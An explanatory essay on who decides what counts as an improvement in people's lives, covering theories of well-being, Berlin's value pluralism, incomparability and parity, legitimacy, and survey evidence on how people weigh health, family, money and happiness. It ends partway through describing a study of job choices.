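# Who decides what counts as an improvement in people's lives: plural values, disagreement and aggregation

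## What does it mean to say that people's lives have improved?

Governments, aid agencies and voters often choose policies to improve people's lives. Each such choice depends on a view of what makes a life better, and people disagree about that. One person may care most about health and a long life, another about religious duty, family or independence. Whose view should guide a shared decision is a question in ethics, political philosophy and social choice theory, the study of how many people's rankings or votes can be combined into one decision.

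Philosophers usually use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person in itself (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*). Pleasure or friendship may be part of well-being, while money is only useful for getting it. A conception of the good is a person's own view of what makes a life go well. The political philosopher John Rawls called it "an ordered family of final ends and aims" (quoted in the reference entry *Conception of the good*, 2015). Legitimacy is the moral right of a body, such as a state or a village council, to make and enforce decisions for others.

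A person's conception of the good usually includes more than their own well-being. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood imagines a student, Korva, who loves meat but comes to think that buying it from factory farms is wrong. If she gives it up, she enjoys her meals less, grows more distant from her friends and family, and loses some of her health. Heathwood stipulates that the moral reasons are sound, so this life is morally better, but it is worse for Korva herself. A life can also gain in meaning or excellence without gaining in well-being, since mastering a difficult skill often takes sacrifice. Someone who says that a policy improved people's lives may therefore mean that people became better off or that they came to live more worthily, and evidence for one claim may not be evidence for the other.

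### Facts and values in a claim of improvement

Statistics can show that incomes rose or deaths fell, but not how much each change matters, so they leave open whether lives improved overall. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed an independent group of experts to propose measures of progress beyond gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces. The group's report, the United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), compares GDP with other trends. In Northern America, median GDP per head grew from about 43,100 to about 53,700 dollars a year over roughly two decades from 2000. Healthy life expectancy there, the number of years a newborn can expect to live in good health, reached 68.3 years, stagnated in the early 2010s and then fell to just under 67, about where it had started. In Eastern Africa, GDP per head rose from 509 to 846 dollars, while an index of how much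 of the region's biodiversity remained intact fell from 73% to 68%. Two people can accept all these figures and still disagree about whether life in either region improved.

The United Nations group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators, and its members could not agree on a headline index. The group acknowledged that when one indicator rises and another falls, a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall. A single index can, but only after someone has chosen the weights. Suppose a country scores its health and its income on scales from 0 to 1. Over ten years the health score falls from 0.80 to 0.76 and the income score rises from 0.60 to 0.66. With equal weights, the combined score rises by 0.01. With a weight of 0.7 on health and 0.3 on income, it falls by 0.01. The combined score falls whenever the weight on health is above 0.6, and measuring health or income more precisely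 will not show whether the right weight is above or below that. A survey could find out what weights people would choose, but using those weights means deciding that people's preferences should settle the matter. The Human Development Index, a long-running UN measure that combines several dimensions of development, weights them equally, a choice the group calls transparent but "essentially arbitrary".

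Values also enter before anyone combines indicators, when researchers define what they are measuring. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claim" for an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is an example. Researchers can time the commute with a clock, but to measure well-being they have to decide whether to record commuters' moods, their satisfaction with their lives, or how well they function at work and at home. That decision is partly a judgment about what is good for the commuters.

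Alexandrova considers a way to keep value judgments out of science, drawn from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, which is to make scientific claims conditional. A scientist could say that if well-being is life satisfaction, then people with long commutes tend to have less of it. This reports a relation without endorsing a view of the good. Alexandrova objects that researchers must still make value judgments. There are too many theories of well-being to test them all, including theories on which it consists in a meditative state or in knowledge of God, so researchers must choose the ones they find plausible. They also make value judgments throughout a study. Research on children, for instance, may require a judgment about what counts as healthy parental involvement. Conditional claims are still useful because they show the assumption about well-being to readers who may reject it. Researchers and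 officials often leave that assumption unstated. Alexandrova reports that a UK Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!", as if the method involved no choice of values. Alexandrova calls this danger "inattention" and distinguishes it from "imposition", where researchers build into their measures a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject.

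Many claims about improvement are still uncontroversial. Heathwood points out that no one seriously disputes that health, safety, peace, knowledge and wealth promote well-being, though people disagree about why they do. If fewer infants die and nothing else gets worse, that is a gain under every major theory of well-being. Disagreement between the theories starts to matter when a policy trades one good against another.

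### Theories of well-being

To test whether something is good for a person in itself, Heathwood suggests imagining that the person gets it without any of its usual effects. A lottery win does not benefit someone who immediately loses all the money in a foolish investment, and a dental check-up does not benefit someone with no teeth, so both are good only for their usual effects. Theories of well-being are attempts to identify what is good for a person in itself.

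Hedonism holds that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, thought a pleasure's value depends mainly on how long it lasts and how intense it is. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users a lifetime of whatever experiences they most valued, such as writing a great novel, though none of the events would be real. Many people would refuse to plug in. Hedonists can reply that this reluctance is a useful habit but poor evidence against their view, because people get more pleasure when they pursue real activities for their own sake than when they aim at pleasure directly.

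Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true. They can easily explain what is missing in the experience machine, because hallucinating that you are writing a novel does not fulfil a desire to write one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these theories became dominant through economics, because pleasure is hard to measure and compare, while people's choices seem to reveal what they prefer. But some desires seem to be bad guides to a person's good. A man who has lived in a monastery since early childhood may choose to stay only because he has no idea what life outside is like. Some theorists therefore count only the desires that a person would have if fully informed. Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who wants above all to count blades of grass challenges even that version, since more information might not change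 his wish.

Life satisfaction theories, which are more popular with social scientists than with philosophers, identify well-being with a person's favourable judgment of their life as a whole. Researchers measure this by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. Some philosophers regard the view as a desire theory limited to desires about the overall shape of a life. But if people are mistaken about what has happened, their reported satisfaction may not match whether those desires have been fulfilled.

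Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship or achievement, are good even for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Critics find this élitist. One response is a hybrid theory, in which the items on the list benefit only people who enjoy or want them. Another is that being élitist does not make a theory false.

These theories can disagree about the same life. Alexandrova mentions a tortured artist who eagerly endorses her life. Suppose also that the artist's strongest desire is for her paintings to outlast her, and that a flood has just destroyed the store where she keeps them without her knowing. Hedonism implies that her life is going badly, because she is in anguish most of the time. A life satisfaction theory implies that it is going well, because she endorses it. A desire theory implies that she is worse off than she believes, because what she wants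 most will not happen. An objective list theory would probably give a mixed answer, counting her artistic achievement in her favour and her suffering and false belief against her. Researchers' measures differ in the same ways. As Alexandrova notes, a study that tracks only emotions cannot show that the artist is doing well, and a study that relies on life satisfaction cannot show that a constant complainer is.

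### A valley with money for one project

The problem grows when many people share one decision. Suppose a valley's residents fall into three groups of equal size. Their council can afford only one of three projects: a clinic, a road that would bring jobs, or the protection of a river that is central to customary life there. The groups rank the projects as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
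|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Clinic | Jobs | River |
| Group 2 | Jobs | River | Clinic |
| Group 3 | River | Clinic | Jobs |

The residents could agree on every forecast, including how many illnesses the clinic would treat and what wages the road would bring, and still rank the projects this way. The table shows only the order of their preferences, not how strongly group 2 prefers jobs to the river or how much anyone would gain from a given project. People may also have different reasons for the same ranking. Some members of group 3 may think that they themselves will live better beside a healthy river, while others may think that they owe its protection to their ancestors, even if this leaves them worse off. Since each project comes first for one group and last for another, counting first choices gives the council no winner. Majority votes between pairs of projects don't produce one either,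 because each project would lose to one of the others.

### Four questions that people run together

The council's problem contains four questions:

- What is good for each person in the valley?
- Who is entitled to judge that?
- How should the council combine the judgments or interests of all the residents?
- What would permit it to act on the result while some of them object?

What is good for a person, who may judge it, and what standard a policy should use are separate questions, but people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. A hedonist might trust residents to know their own pleasures best, or might trust a doctor who has watched many patients adjust to an illness. An objective list theorist might still give each resident the last word, believing that officials make worse mistakes. Defenders of life satisfaction surveys sometimes recommend them as democratic because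 respondents assess their lives by whatever they themselves consider important. Alexandrova and Fabian reply in *Democratising Measurement* that nobody has asked the respondents whether life satisfaction captures what they mean by well-being, or whether a numerical scale can express it. Researchers have still chosen the standard. Alexandrova and Fabian argue that for public policy this choice should go through a legitimate political process that includes the people it affects.

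Even if the council knew exactly how each project would affect each resident, it would still have to combine those effects, deciding whether a large benefit to a few patients outweighs a small rise in income for many workers. It would also have to decide whether to combine residents' judgments about what should happen or their interests, meaning what would in fact benefit them. A retired farmer who votes for the road for the sake of younger neighbours, for example, expresses a judgment that differs from the farmer's own interest. The difficulty of combining benefits can also arise within one person if value pluralism is correct, meaning that there are several basic values and none reduces to another or to a common master value.

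In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2009) argues that knowing what is best does not by itself give someone the right to do it. He calls the mistaken inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In medicine, for example, patients have good reason to defer to a doctor's knowledge, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from their consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Expertise alone is not enough, partly because people can reasonably doubt who the experts are. Theories of well-being also leave open who has the right to act on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can hold a highly élitist view of what is good for people and still oppose all paternalism, that is, interference with people for their own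 good.

Bagg and Knight's *Legitimacy* (2014) describes the general problem as "why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do". Sociologists often use "legitimacy" in a descriptive sense that goes back to Max Weber, in which a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe it is. In the moral sense, a regime is legitimate if it really has the right it claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) also separates legitimacy from justice. On Rawls's view, for instance, an institution can be legitimate and still unjust.

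In the valley, a panel of doctors and economists might show unanimously that the clinic would do the most good on every theory of well-being. The council would then have a strong reason to recommend the clinic, but it would also need a claim to decide for the whole valley before spending common money over the objections of group 2, which ranks the clinic last. The panel's findings do not provide that claim. A fair vote for the road might, though it would not prove that the road was better for the people who live there.

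## Are there many human goods, and can they be ranked?

Someone in the valley who wants a clinic cares about health, while someone who wants to protect the river may care about a debt to ancestors. If both things matter for the same underlying reason, such as making people happy, the council only has to find out which project produces more happiness. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin rejected the idea of a single underlying value in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the best-known defence of value pluralism.

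### Berlin's pluralism

Berlin observed that many of the things people value for their own sake clash. Justice can conflict with generosity, public loyalties with private ones, and social justice with more than a modest amount of individual liberty. People therefore have to choose between "ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute", and whatever they choose, they give up something of real value. He denied that anyone could grade all values on a single scale. Such a scale would turn a moral decision into something "which a slide rule could, in principle, perform".

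Berlin called the opposing view monism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* sums it up in three assumptions: every genuine question has exactly one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together. If justice demands a punishment and mercy counsels against it, a monist must think somebody has misunderstood justice or mercy. Berlin thought a judge could understand both perfectly and still face the conflict.

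Berlin's evidence was ordinary experience, which he thought gives no reason to suppose that all good things are compatible. But he also held that our inability to have everything is a necessary truth, not just bad luck, and experience alone can't establish that. The encyclopedia adds, on his behalf, that removing the conflicts permanently would mean changing the values themselves. For example, mercy would hardly be mercy if it never spared anyone a deserved punishment.

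Berlin also thought monism was dangerous. In an essay published in 1998, *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, he wrote that monism's consequence is that "those who know should command those who do not". Estlund calls this step from expertise to authority a fallacy, and a monist can refuse to take it. Bentham, a hedonist and therefore a monist, campaigned for democratic reform. If monism has encouraged tyrants, that is a reason to be careful with it, but it could still be true.

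### The monist reply

Monists can accept that people pursue many different things, but they claim that these things are good because of one further value they share. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains that one value reduces to another if there is nothing more to having the first than having the second. For example, a painting's beauty reduces to pleasure if it consists only in the pleasure the painting gives to people who look at it. A hedonist could treat the river in the same way and say that it benefits residents only through the enjoyment they get from walking beside it and the contentment they feel when they honour their ancestors.

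The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) notes that a monist can advise people not to think about the single value when they decide, much as hedonists advise against pursuing pleasure directly. So monism could be true even though people deliberate as if there were many values.

Pluralists often appeal to regret. Suppose you take a thrilling job in a distant city and leave your friends behind. You might be sure that you chose correctly and still reasonably regret what you gave up. This regret would be puzzling if only the amount of pleasure mattered, because nobody regrets taking the larger of two piles of identical coins. Pluralists such as Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker explain it by saying that the lost friendship was less good overall but good in a different way.

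Monists can answer that pleasures differ too. Stocker himself pointed out that the sharp rush of hearing good news is unlike the slow pleasure of an afternoon on a beach, so a person could regret missing one while enjoying the other. But the more such differences monists admit, the closer they come to pluralism. John Stuart Mill's theory shows how hard it is to tell the two views apart. Mill said that happiness was the only ultimate good, but also that some pleasures are of a higher kind, which no quantity of lower pleasures can outweigh. He said that to tell which are higher, we should ask people who have experienced both which they prefer. Mill seems to believe in at least two basic goods if these preferences are just evidence of a difference that exists anyway, but in only one if being preferred by such people is what makes a pleasure better.

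Chang reports that most philosophers find monism implausible, but also that the dispute depends on how to count values, a question on which philosophers have made little progress. The regret argument seems to count against a monism of uniform pleasure, which would let the council add up the effects of every project in one unit. The argument is much weaker against a monism that allows different kinds of pleasure, but that version would not give the council a single unit either.

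### Pluralism is not relativism, and neither is disagreement

Berlin thought that human values are many but limited in number ("let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26"), and that they are objective because pursuing them is part of being human. He could therefore understand why someone in other circumstances would live by a value he did not pursue himself. People sometimes confuse this with relativism, the view that everyone has their own values and nobody is right. Berlin rejected relativism, which he compared to a difference over whether to take milk in coffee, where there is nothing to be right about. He could also condemn what he understood, as he did with the Nazis, whom he thought sane but "wickedly wrong" and badly mistaken about the facts, and whom he thought others had to fight.

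The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin observes that he called values both objective and human creations, but never made clear how the two fit together. It adds that his test for relativism is odd, since a person who takes milk in coffee can understand why someone else does not. However, whether there are many values and whether values are objective are separate questions. A relativist could also be a monist, holding that pleasure is the only good but that this is true only by our culture's standards.

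Pluralism also differs from disagreement between people. One person can face plural values alone, as a hermit might when choosing whether to spend a free hour praying or finishing a poem. Monists can disagree with each other. Two hedonists on the valley's council might argue for years about whether the clinic or the river would bring more pleasure, and a third monist might tell them both that knowledge is the only real good. So neither disagreement nor unanimity in the valley would show whether pluralism is true.

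### Incommensurable and incomparable

If there are several basic values, people may lack a common measure for weighing them. The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics. The Pythagoreans found that no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal, yet anyone can see that the diagonal is longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) concludes that two things can lack a common unit even though one is correctly judged better. They are incomparable only if neither is better and they are not equally good. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" to mean the same thing, which has caused much confusion.

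Incommensurability by itself matters for policy. Chang notes that if no single unit measures all values, cost-benefit analysis can't weigh goods accurately, because it expresses everything in money. A government deciding on workplace safety rules could not measure the lives saved and the price of the equipment on one scale, but it could still judge that the lives matter more. Berlin's talk of the slide rule fits this moderate position, although in some passages he seems to go further and suggest that people can only choose arbitrarily between values.

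Incomparability is the greater threat to rational choice. Many philosophers believe that if two options are incomparable in the respects that matter, no reason can justify choosing one over the other. But it is unclear whether any options are incomparable in this way.

### The small-improvement argument

The main argument that some goods cannot be ranked against each other starts from an example of Raz's. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. A small improvement to the legal career, such as a slightly higher salary, would make it better than it was, but it still would not seem better than the musical career. The argument has the following steps.

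1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. The improved legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical career.
4. Suppose that the original legal career and the musical career were equally good. Then the improved legal career, being better than one of them, would have to be better than the other too.
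5. That contradicts step 3, so the two careers are not equally good.
6. By steps 1 and 5, the legal career is not better than the musical career, not worse, and not equally good.

Step 4 is easier to see with numbers. If both careers scored 70, an improved legal career at 71 would beat the musical one. The logic is sound, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the judgments in steps 1 to 3. People who accept the conclusion still disagree about what relation, if any, holds between the careers.

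Raz concludes that the careers are incomparable. Ruth Chang thinks instead that there is a fourth way for two things to compare, which she calls being "on a par". To argue that very different things can be comparable, she considers the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their fields are so different that it would be wrong to call them equally creative. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before. It starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang claims that a small difference of a single kind can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If that is right, we can work back up the line one sculptor at a time and conclude that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too.

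Chang's argument looks rather like the puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet if you remove enough grains, no heap is left. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's reasoning works the same way, because "is comparable with" is vague. Chang had foreseen this objection and argued that the expression is not vague, but Elson finds that defence unsuccessful. If the objection is right, the line of sculptors is not a good reason to think the careers are on a par, though they still could be.

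Other philosophers also explain the original example by vagueness. John Broome suggests holding the musical career fixed and lining up possible legal careers from much worse to much better. We hesitate about some of the careers in the middle. Raz thinks it is false that these are better than the musical career and false that they are worse. Broome thinks both claims are neither true nor false, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. If Broome is right, step 1 of the argument claims too much, because we could say only that neither career is clearly better. His own argument depends on a principle to which critics have found many counterexamples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incommensurable values. A simpler argument for his view is that everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, so we may not need a new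 relation to explain our hesitation.

The last possibility is ignorance. Donald Regan holds that one option is always better or the two are equally good, but that it is sometimes hard to know which. This is the simplest view, but it has more difficulty with step 3. If someone's evidence for the two careers were evenly balanced, even a small rise in the lawyer's salary should settle the decision, and for most people it doesn't. A defender can answer that our evidence is too rough to balance so exactly.

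### The clinic or the river

Chang holds that one thing can be better than another only in some respect. The clinic is clearly better for treating illness, and the river for preserving customary life. The council is struggling to decide which would do more to improve residents' lives overall. Suppose that after long study neither seems better, even when the council adds one more nurse to the plans for the clinic.

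If the reason is ignorance, there is a right answer that the council has not found. It should gather more evidence if it can afford to, and otherwise act on its best guess. If the reason is vagueness, more evidence about nurses and fish will not settle which project is better, because it is unclear how much each consideration has to count for a project to be "better". The council could adopt a more precise standard, but it should admit that another precise standard would have matched what people mean by a better life equally well.

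If the projects are incomparable, the council has good reasons for each but no reason that favours one over the other. It could draw lots. If they are on a par, Chang thinks a rational choice is still possible. *Parity, interval value, and choice* distinguishes three senses in which a choice can be rationally permissible and argues that parity has a role in practical reasoning that neither equality nor incomparability could have. A council that accepted this could pick either the river or the clinic without making a mistake. But members who favour the river could not honestly tell the residents who wanted the clinic that the evidence showed the river was better.

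Parity and incomparability also raise a problem for the plausible principle that a change is an improvement if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Suppose the council is giving jobs to two residents, Ana and Ben. For each of them, being a nurse and being a river warden are on a par, and slightly higher pay in one job would not make it better than the other. The council considers four plans.

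| Plan | Ana's job | Ben's job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nurse, higher pay | Warden |
| 2 | Nurse | Nurse, higher pay |
| 3 | Warden, higher pay | Nurse |
| 4 | Warden | Warden, higher pay |

Plan 1 is better for Ana than plan 2, since she does the same job for more money, and it is not worse for Ben, for whom the two jobs are on a par. By the principle, plan 1 is therefore better than plan 2. In the same way, plan 2 is better than plan 3 because Ben gains, plan 3 is better than plan 4 because Ana gains, and plan 4 is better than plan 1 because Ben gains. Each plan is then better than the next in a circle, which is impossible. The philosopher Brian Hedden concludes that the principle is false. A safer version says that a change is an improvement if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. This avoids the circle, because a job that is on a par with another is not at least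 as good as it. An official's promise that a reform will make some people better off and nobody worse off therefore does not guarantee that the reform is an improvement.

### Does disagreement show that there is no truth about the good?

Some philosophers take disagreement about values as evidence that there are no objective values. J. L. Mackie gave the classic version of this argument in *Ethics* (1977). Moral outlooks vary greatly between societies and periods, and Mackie thought the best explanation was that people's convictions reflect the ways of life they grew up in. He suggested, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. If so, we don't need to suppose that anyone is perceiving an objective value. Mackie knew that disagreement alone proves little, since historians and biologists also disagree about matters of fact. But he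 thought that scientists usually disagree because they are drawing uncertain conclusions from limited evidence, and that moral disagreement generally doesn't arise this way.

Realists, who believe there are objective truths about value, reply that much of the apparent disagreement about values has other causes. People who agree that children should be healthy may still disagree about vaccines. Berlin likewise traced the Nazis' values partly to false beliefs about race. The same value can also call for different customs in different conditions, so a desert people and a fishing people might both honour the dead but bury them differently. And self-interest can distort judgment about what is good, as it can about anything else.

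These explanations probably do not cover every case. Two residents of the valley could agree about all the facts, have nothing personal at stake, and still rank health and custom differently. But pluralism gives the realist another reply. If health and loyalty to ancestors are both real goods and neither outranks the other, we should expect thoughtful people to weigh them differently. Their disagreement would then be compatible with an objective truth, namely that neither project is better. The philosopher David Brink has similarly argued that realists need not think every moral dispute has a single correct resolution. Realists also point out that philosophers disagree about whether Mackie's argument succeeds. If persistent disagreement showed that a question had no answer, that question would have no answer either.

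So disagreement about the good is some evidence against objective values, but not strong evidence. Its strength depends partly on how much disagreement would remain if people had the same facts. Disagreement may be a better reason to be less sure of your own view of a good life. You have some reason for doubt if equally careful and informed people reject your view, even if there is a truth about the matter. But a council can't work out what to do just from being unsure. Nor would it have to be tolerant if it discovered that there are no objective values, since tolerance would then have no objective value either.

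### Does pluralism support liberalism?

Berlin believed that pluralism supports negative liberty, the absence of interference by other people. In 1958 he wrote that pluralism "entails" a measure of negative liberty, and forty years later that "toleration and liberal consequences follow" from it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he on the whole saw a natural affinity between the two rather than a logical connection. His argument is roughly that basic values conflict, that in many conflicts no single choice is right, and that the state therefore should not impose one by force.

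If pluralism is true, a ruler can't justify forcing everyone into one way of life with the common excuse that it is the only good one. But a government could admit that liberty, order and tradition are all real goods and still decide to put order and tradition first in its country. That government hasn't made the monist's mistake, and pluralism doesn't imply that it should put liberty first. Berlin himself saw liberty as only one value among many, and he accepted that it must sometimes give way, as when states compel children to go to school.

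John Gray accepts that pluralism is true and argues that it undermines liberalism as a political philosophy for all societies, since other regimes may embody genuine values that liberal ones sacrifice. He proposes instead a negotiated peace between ways of life, which he calls modus vivendi. Robert Talisse objects more generally that pluralism, as a claim about what values are like, implies nothing by itself about how a state should treat its citizens.

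William Galston and George Crowder have tried to fill the gap. Galston adds a presumption in favour of what he calls expressive liberty, the freedom of individuals and groups to live by their own sense of what gives life meaning. Anyone who wants to restrict that freedom must then justify doing so, and pluralism makes this harder. Crowder argues that when values conflict and no general rule can settle the conflict, choosing well takes independent, critical thought, and that liberal societies are best at developing people's capacity for it. Both arguments are reasonable, but each needs a premise that pluralism does not supply. Galston's presumption is itself a judgment about how much liberty matters. Crowder has to assume that people should choose for themselves rather than defer to a priest, a parent or a well-trained official.

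Berlin offered something like the missing premise when he said that people value the freedom to choose so highly because they have to choose between ultimate ends. But having to choose doesn't fully explain why people would value that freedom, since some find hard choices a burden and would gladly hand them over. To get from "there are many values" to "let people choose", we must add that it matters who chooses, for instance because a life goes better when the person living it has chosen it, or because adults have a right not to be ruled in such matters. Liberals can also defend toleration without relying on pluralism, as Rawls did by starting from the fact that reasonable people disagree.

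Even with such a premise, letting people choose works best for decisions that each person can make separately. A resident of the valley can decide alone whether to see a doctor or join the ceremonies at the river. But the council has money for only one project, and the people who would have chosen differently will have to accept the result.

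## How much do people disagree about what makes a life good?

In the valley, each group ranks first something that another group ranks last. We need surveys and experiments to find out whether real people differ this much, but "disagreement" can mean several things. Two residents might disagree about what matters at all, if one thinks that ceremonies by the river make a life better and the other sees no value in them. They might agree that health and ceremonies both matter but weigh them differently. Or they might share values but disagree about the facts, such as how many patients the clinic would treat.

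The evidence, much of it American, suggests that people mostly agree on which things matter but differ a great deal over how much each one matters. It provides little information about disagreement over facts, because researchers usually tell respondents what each option would lead to.

### Trading one part of life for another

People asked what is important to them can answer that everything is. The stated-choice method prevents this by making them choose one thing over another. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) used it to study 126 "aspects" of well-being, from the happiness of one's family to having one's traditions honoured. The respondents were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They rated their current level of each aspect from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes to two aspects, such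 as 4 more points of one or 7 more points of the other, with everything else in their lives staying the same. In about half of the questions, both changes were for the worse.

These choices show how much a person values one more point of each aspect. Economists call this the aspect's marginal utility, and we can call it its weight. The model assumes that people multiply each aspect's weight by the size of the change and pick the option with the larger result. Suppose someone prefers 4 more points of health to 7 more points of happiness. A point of health is then worth at least 7/4, or 1.75, times as much to them as a point of happiness. If they also prefer 8 points of happiness to 3 points of health, it is worth at most 8/3, or about 2.7, times as much. Further choices narrow the range. The model allows for random error because people sometimes contradict themselves, and it gives more influence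 to respondents who answer consistently.

The main estimates are based on 574,282 choices by 896 people, about 640 each. For parents, a point of their children's health was worth about 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. Other highly valued aspects, mostly related to family, money and health, were typically worth 5 to 20 times the average, and life satisfaction only about twice. In a revised summary of the paper, Benjamin and colleagues still put family, money and health first, but also described happiness, life satisfaction and meaning as important.

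The low weight on life satisfaction may partly reflect the instruction to hold everything else fixed. It is hard to imagine becoming more satisfied with your life while your health, family and finances stay the same. Life satisfaction did better in an earlier trade-off study, *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012), which described changes in words such as "slightly higher" and "much higher" instead of points. Among 4,608 Americans, life satisfaction ranked 11th of 108 aspects, and the well-being of one's family ranked first.

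That earlier study is also the best evidence here that people agree on which things matter. Of 113 aspects of a person's own life, 111 had a positive weight on average, and the two exceptions were social status and power over other people. But an aspect that most people want and a few reject would still have a positive average. The researchers also worded every item so that more of it would conventionally seem desirable. The 2025 model can't detect rejection because it assumes that every weight is above zero, so someone who thought an aspect worthless would look like someone who gave it a very small weight.

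### Individuals differ more than groups do

In the 2025 study, people agreed most closely about standard survey measures such as happiness and life satisfaction. Even for these, someone one standard deviation above the typical weight valued a point 1.8 to 2.6 times as much as the typical person did. On the model's assumptions, about one person in six is above that level, and another one in six is at least as far below the typical weight. Someone one standard deviation above the typical weight would value a point between 3 and 7 times as much as someone one standard deviation below it. People differed more about most other aspects.

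The averages for different groups, however, were very similar. Benjamin and colleagues found only one clear difference between men and women, which was that women cared more about not feeling anxious. They found no significant differences by education and no systematic ones by income. Older people gave more weight to physical health, and Republicans and religious people gave more weight to having their traditions honoured. If the valley is similar, a council that consulted one typical member of each age, sex and income group would miss most of the disagreement.

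One reason for caution is that the 896 respondents were unusually persistent, since they had all finished a long series of follow-up surveys. Another is that the model pulls each person's estimated weights towards the sample average, which can make groups look more alike than they are.

Groups also differ more when people think about policy than when they think about their own lives. In part of the 2012 trade-off study, respondents imagined a national vote on policies that would affect everyone. The correlation between different groups' weights ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 in choices about their own lives, where 1 would mean the same pattern of weights. In the policy votes it ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, and was lowest between liberals and conservatives. Of 131 aspects, liberals ranked the condition of animals, nature and the environment first, while conservatives ranked it 113th. Conservatives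 ranked people's ability to have and raise children 8th, while liberals ranked it 111th.

Some of this gap is probably noise, because each person answered only five of these policy questions but eleven personal ones, and because these two examples are among the most extreme. Even so, the disagreement is large. Conservatives gave nature some weight, but only about a quarter as much as liberals did. So residents of the valley who want similar things for themselves might still disagree about the river.

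### Different needs can look like different values

Two people with the same values can give health different weights because one of them is ill. The 2025 study could test for this because respondents had rated their current level of each aspect. For many aspects, especially health and financial security, people who had less gave more weight to an improvement. For others, people who had less gave it about the same weight or even less, which suggests that tastes differed. For example, people who love excitement may arrange their lives to have a lot of it and still want more.

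Benjamin and colleagues checked this interpretation by asking respondents to think of people who don't care about getting more of something, and to say whether those people already had plenty of it or didn't value it much. Where respondents thought having plenty was the main reason, weights tended to fall more steeply as levels rose. The correlation was 0.41, so this explains only part of the pattern.

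Some of the measured variation in weights therefore reflects people's circumstances rather than disagreement about what makes a life good. If group 1 ranks the clinic first because its members are often ill, members of group 2 might do the same if they were ill as often. Surveys that ask only how happy, healthy or secure people are have the opposite problem, because a country's low score might mean either that people there can't get what they want or that they want other things more.

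### How much is enough?

People who agree that something is good may still disagree about how much of it they want. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, and later 5,650 people in 27, about their ideal lives. One question was "If you could choose your level of health, what level would you choose?" Answers ran from 0 to 100, and for happiness, 0 meant only sadness and 100 only happiness. Average ideals for health, happiness, pleasure, freedom and self-esteem mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the smaller study, more than a third wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted happiness without any sadness.

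The researchers predicted more moderate ideals in "holistic" cultures, meaning places influenced mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. In the larger study, people in six such places, including China, India and Japan, had an average ideal of 72, compared with 78 elsewhere. When people imagined a pill that would keep them young, the median person in the holistic cultures wanted to live to 100, compared with 150 elsewhere.

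But after accounting for demographic differences, the division between cultures explained only about 3% of the remaining variation in ideals. The averages for Germany and Poland, which the researchers did not class as holistic, were close to Japan's. People's ideals for their society, on matters such as morality and equal opportunity, did not differ reliably between the two sets of cultures.

These answers count against assuming that everyone wants as much happiness as possible. But they do not show how much weight people give to happiness relative to other things. Someone whose ideal happiness is 75 might give up more to rise from 40 to 50 than someone whose ideal is 95.

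In some cultures people tend to avoid the ends of a scale on any question, which could produce the same results. Hornsey and colleagues reply that people wrote in their ideal lifespans without using a scale, and that Indonesians and Filipinos had high ideals although their countries are also Asian and collectivist. These are good points, but they may not settle the matter for every country. South Koreans had the lowest average of the 27 countries on both personal and social ideals, yet the ideal IQ they wrote in was the third highest, as we might expect if they were reluctant to choose high numbers on a scale. Translation is also a difficulty, because translating the questions into each language and back again catches mistakes but can't guarantee that a word like "pleasure" has the same overtones everywhere.

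### Do people choose what they expect to make them happiest?

If people always chose what they expected to make them happiest, researchers could treat happiness scores as a measure of how far people achieve their goals. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether people choose this way, using responses from 2,699 Americans. In one scenario, a job paying $80,000 a year allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while a job paying $140,000 allowed only 6. Many respondents said which job they thought would give them a happier life and which they would choose.

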